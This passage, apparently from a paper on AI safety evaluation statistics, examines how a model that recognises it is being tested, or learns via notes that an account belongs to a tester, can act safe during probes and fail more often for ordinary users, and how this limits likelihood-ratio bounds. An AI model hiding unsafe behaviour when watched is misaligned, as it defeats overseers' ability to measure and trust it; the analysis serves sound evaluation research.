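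An evaluator might keep only the probes in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. This would recover the 2% if suspicion always showed in the response and the prompts that raised none were otherwise like the rest. Neither assumption seems safe. A model can recognize a test without any sign of this in its response, and blatant attacks are probably easier to recognize than subtle ones. The sign of suspicion is also part of the response, so the evaluator would be conditioning on an outcome, which need not be ancillary.

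Kaur describes a further limit that applies when a model adopts a single policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested. Every probe then gives information only about that policy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model will act exactly like an acceptable one throughout the test. Then even a million safe responses are at least half as probable from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.5. An evaluator who began with even odds must still assign a probability of at least one third to the model being unsafe. To reach the ratio of 0.01 required in Kaur's release example, the evaluator would need to be at least 99% sure before the test that an unsafe model would not hide this way.

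A model can also change during the campaign, for example if it keeps notes about each account between conversations. Suppose it fails 2% of the time for a new account, but after 20 probes it treats the account as a tester's and fails only 0.1% of the time. About half the time, a batch of 300 probes from that account will have no failures, and the evaluator will report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. A model with a constant failure rate of 2% would produce such a batch only 0.2% of the time.

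In this case the category's failure rate depends on what the model has already seen. The likelihood is therefore no longer a product of powers of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the final batch measures a model that the exploration may have made more cautious. The martingale bound still holds for the average failure probability of the prompts as the evaluator sent them, but that probability may be much lower than an ordinary user's. The evaluator can deal with memory by resetting the model and using a new account for each probe, but hiding the fact that it is being tested is harder. Prompts drawn from real conversations, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, probably contain fewer clues than prompts written by a red team, although the tools and files around a simulated task can still reveal that it is simulated. Grading a random sample of actual use avoids the problem, but is possible only after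 users have the model.
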